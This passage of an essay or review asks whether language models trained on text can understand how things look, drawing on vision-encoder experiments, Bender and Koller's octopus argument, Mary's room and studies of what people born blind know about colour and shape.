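| Shared layers plus vision-only parts in the first eight | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Shared layers plus vision-only parts in the last eight | 35.1 | 23.3 |

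The wider and deeper networks had as many extra parameters as the encoder but scored no better on average than the shared layers alone. Extra parameters helped most when they processed only images and were in the early layers. A separate branch in the first eight layers that processed both text and images raised the average to 42.3, just over half the gain from the vision-only version. Vision-only parameters did not have to form a separate encoder. Across five sizes, up to 6.4 billion parameters, models without vision-only parameters needed about three times as much computing to match those with an encoder. The gap was largest for text and charts, where small details matter and general knowledge helps little.

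A model without a full encoder matched the encoder's performance when it had a richer first step for combining image patches and received images of 640 by 640 pixels instead of 224 by 224. Higher-resolution images and better initial processing may therefore make up for a missing encoder.

The most direct test of text training began with a language model already trained on a trillion tokens. Brown and colleagues continued its training with images, using each design in turn. The version without vision-only parameters fell further behind, though it should have caught up if text training had prepared the shared layers to process images. A new encoder trained together with the language model did as well as vision-only parts inside it. All the designs kept nearly the same language scores, so the model lost little of what it had learned from text when vision was added.

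## Whether knowledge from text counts as visual understanding

Suppose a text-only model correctly states that coconuts are round, brown and hairy. Some researchers would count this as understanding what coconuts look like, while others would say the model has only learned which words go together. Experiments can check some of the claims each side makes, but they can't settle on their own what "understanding" should cover.

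### The octopus argument

The best-known case against text-only understanding comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They distinguish form, meaning the observable side of language such as marks on a page, from meaning itself. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to convey:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

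E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use e to convey i. One pair might be "Open the window!" and the wish to have a certain window open. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. The argument then has three premises:

1. A model trained only to predict text receives only form.
2. Meaning links form to something outside language.
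3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn that link.

Such a model therefore does not learn meaning. Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it detects patterns well and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

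The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only send back something B often wrote, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks, the octopus cannot help. It also could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's language models produce sensible advice about bears. This is limited evidence against the argument, because A can see the sticks and the bear and connect the advice to them. In the coconut test, the octopus itself has to connect the word to the object.

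### Objections to the premises

Some text contains more than form. Bender and Koller acknowledge that public code often includes tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. They accept that a model could learn what code does from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. That condition seems unnecessary, since a model that works out what a program does will predict the expected output better. Drawing code can similarly link words to shapes, for example when the code for a yellow oval includes the comment "lemon". Their argument also covers only models trained purely to predict text, and most chat models now receive a lot of other training.

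Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand "justice", which has no visible referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", which has no referent at all. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on how stamps look. A country could issue glass or microscopic stamps, and they would still be stamps because people would pay for them and attach them to letters.

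This objection works better against a theory based on physical objects than against Bender and Koller's definition, which allows intents about abstract or imaginary worlds. It also matters less for appearance, because how a coconut looks is a fact about something outside language, whatever gives the word "coconut" its meaning. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks this part of the concept.

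Their objection to the third premise is more relevant to vision. People's concepts shape what they write, so a model might infer those concepts from the text, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often places the parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions. Presumably the zinc had affected the shapes of the proteins in that data.

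Bender and Koller reply that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a model could also generalise from what it has read. In another of their thought experiments, a model trained on English text and separate, unlabelled photographs has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They argue that nothing in its training connects the words to the pictures. However, language and vision models arrange categories in broadly similar ways, which suggests that these arrangements can provide some connection for well-separated categories, though probably not for fine distinctions.

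### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill's alternative is conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. Most people who know that force equals mass times acceleration can't explain what mass ultimately is, yet the equation means something to them. If text reveals enough of these relations, a model trained on it can learn a large part of what words mean.

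But relations alone may not determine which appearance goes with which word. Suppose a model has learned only that red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple lie evenly around a wheel. Turning or flipping the wheel leaves every distance unchanged, so there are 12 equally good ways to match the names to the actual colours. Labelling one colour "red" reduces the possible matches to two, and labelling another "yellow" leaves only one. Real colours are less evenly spaced, which makes the problem easier. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study by Patel and Pavlick in which language models could align their concepts with real ones after a few labelled examples.

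*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism, a related theory that bases a word's meaning on the inferences it supports, needs some interaction with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply to the sceptics, by Mandelkern and Linzen. They argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has long used his name, and that a model trained on that community's writing might be able to refer to things in the same way. This could explain how a model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, but it would not help the model find one. The same paper reports that about half of the researchers polled in 2022 agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

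### What Mary lacks

The philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment helps separate several meanings of "visual understanding". Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. Then she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued that she learns what it is like to see red, and that the physical facts are therefore not all the facts. Some philosophers reply that she gains only new abilities, such as recognising and imagining red.

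Mary already knows the facts about how tomatoes look, but recognising a colour by sight is a different ability. If someone hands her a red card and a green one without labels, she may not be able to tell which is which, though she could name both immediately with a device that measures wavelengths. She has not yet connected what she knows about red with what her eyes send to her brain. Recognising red is also different from experiencing it. A factory machine can sort ripe tomatoes from green ones, and few people would conclude that it experiences red.

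Real people can also know facts about an object without recognising it by sight. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them by sight after gaining vision. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who gained sight through treatment after having little or none. They could distinguish objects visually but could not relate them to objects they already knew.

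Researchers can test a text-only model's knowledge of facts by asking it questions. To test recognition, they have to supply visual information, either through a vision encoder or as numbers, and then work out how much of the result comes from text training. None of the experiments on models test for visual experience. A model's statements are poor evidence of such experience, because people who can see wrote most of the text the model learned from.

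### What people born blind know about appearance

Studies of blind people contradict the philosopher John Locke's view that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that yellow is a texture. Kelli, a four-year-old blind girl whom Landau and Gleitman described in 1985, knew that only eyes can perceive colour.

*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes three experiments by Judy Kim and colleagues with 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults. When asked to name common colours for 54 objects, only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They made similar judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island, which nobody could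 have seen or read about. When asked why objects such as stop signs have their colours, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. Blind participants had therefore learned general principles about colour even where they did not know particular facts.

An earlier study looked at how such knowledge develops. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had 20 blind and 20 sighted adults sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, using an index that gives the chance that two words drawn at random from people's descriptions are the same:

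$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

N is the total number of words and $n_i$ is how often word i occurs. If eight people call an animal "white" and two call it "cream", D is (56 + 2)/90, or 0.64.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, the easiest feature to describe. If blind people mainly remembered what sighted people told them, the two groups should have agreed most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have feathers, but not that they have red breasts.

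The blind participants' errors fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, 63% of them chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot.

However, people may seldom talk about a feature even if it is easy to describe. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours, but this is plausible given the reporting bias that Paik and colleagues found for everyday objects.

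### Word patterns or inference?

In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) argue that Kim and colleagues dismissed language too quickly. They used simple models that learn a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. Distances between the vectors correlated with blind and sighted people's judgments of animals' shape, texture and colour. The vectors also contained information about which animals are related, so even the basis for blind people's inferences could have come from word patterns. For verbs such as "twinkle" and "flare", the models' similarities correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgments and 0.59 with sighted people's, although the two groups' judgments correlated at 0.90.

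In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny agree that language is probably an important source of knowledge about appearance but disagree about how people learn from it. On every feature, blind and sighted people were more similar to each other than to the model, and the model made mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. In the title of their letter on the same debate, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) state that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn typical animal colours.

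Both explanations could be partly right. Someone might learn from word patterns that flamingos are birds, then infer that they have feathers. The goldfish error is also weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than those simple word vectors.

A later experiment included one of these larger models. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book, which benefits from many colours, and an instruction manual, which doesn't. Blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind and sighted people both estimated more colours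 for the objects that benefit from them. Blind participants often explained their answers by what the object was for.

A version of GPT-4 that accepted only text showed the same preference, and its estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of each group. The differences it estimated within pairs correlated more strongly with those of blind people (0.60) than with those of sighted people (0.23, not significant). There were only 30 pairs, and the model may have learned from images, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 reasons as blind people do. Its explanation for the manual began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", which shows why a model's claims about experience carry little weight.

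### Why blind people are an imperfect comparison

People born blind can learn a great deal about appearance without sight, but this doesn't show that text is enough, because blind people can touch and hear, as Yang and colleagues point out. They learn what "round" means by holding balls and cups, and can use that knowledge when someone describes an object they have never touched. Locke thought this was why a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description but not its colour. Kim and colleagues could not rule out that explanation for their own results.

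Touch can give colour words some connection to experience. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) note in *Learning about color from language* that many people born blind associate colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, such as red with "hot". A blind person who learns that red is a hot colour has felt heat, while a text-only model has neither seen red nor felt heat. This difference may partly explain the sensory gap that Xu and colleagues found in models' word ratings.

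Blind people also act on the world and learn language with others. A blind child can pick up a cup, hear its name and ask what colour it is. Bender and Koller cite research suggesting that shared attention to an object helps sighted children learn words, and that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it.

Language models are trained on far more text than any person could read, and large ones reliably name the usual colours of common objects. A text-only model may therefore know more individual facts about appearance than a blind person does, yet have less to connect them to because it lacks the blind person's other senses.

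People can also know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when they sorted the same kinds of food into groups.

### A graded definition

Visual understanding is the ability to use information about how things look. It comes in grades, and each grade in the table needs its own test.

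| Grade | What the system can do | Test | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | State how a kind of thing usually looks | Ask for the typical colours and shapes of many objects | Compare with simple word counts |
| 2. Inference | Work out an appearance that its training text probably didn't state | Ask about invented objects or the result of rotating a shape | Write new questions |
| 3. Described scenes | Answer questions about a particular scene from text about it | Supply a description or drawing code | Remove the text, then swap it for another scene's |
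| 4. Recognition | Identify things from visual input, such as pixels | Supply an image | Swap the image, and test categories left out of the image-text training |

The grades are ordered by how directly a system has to deal with a particular appearance, and a system can reach one grade without reaching those below it. A network trained to sort photographs into numbered categories can recognise a lemon without being able to state that lemons are yellow. Experience is not on the scale because none of these tests measure it.

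At every grade, success with broad distinctions, such as telling birds from trucks, is poor evidence of success with fine ones.

The grade of an experiment depends first on what the system received during the test. Chen and colleagues use image recognition as their measure of visual understanding. GPT-4V's score with photographs is evidence of recognition, while GPT-4's score with Flickr tags is evidence of the third grade. The octopus fails at recognition when it cannot find a coconut, but it could still pass a test of the other three grades if the messages on the cable had described coconuts well enough.
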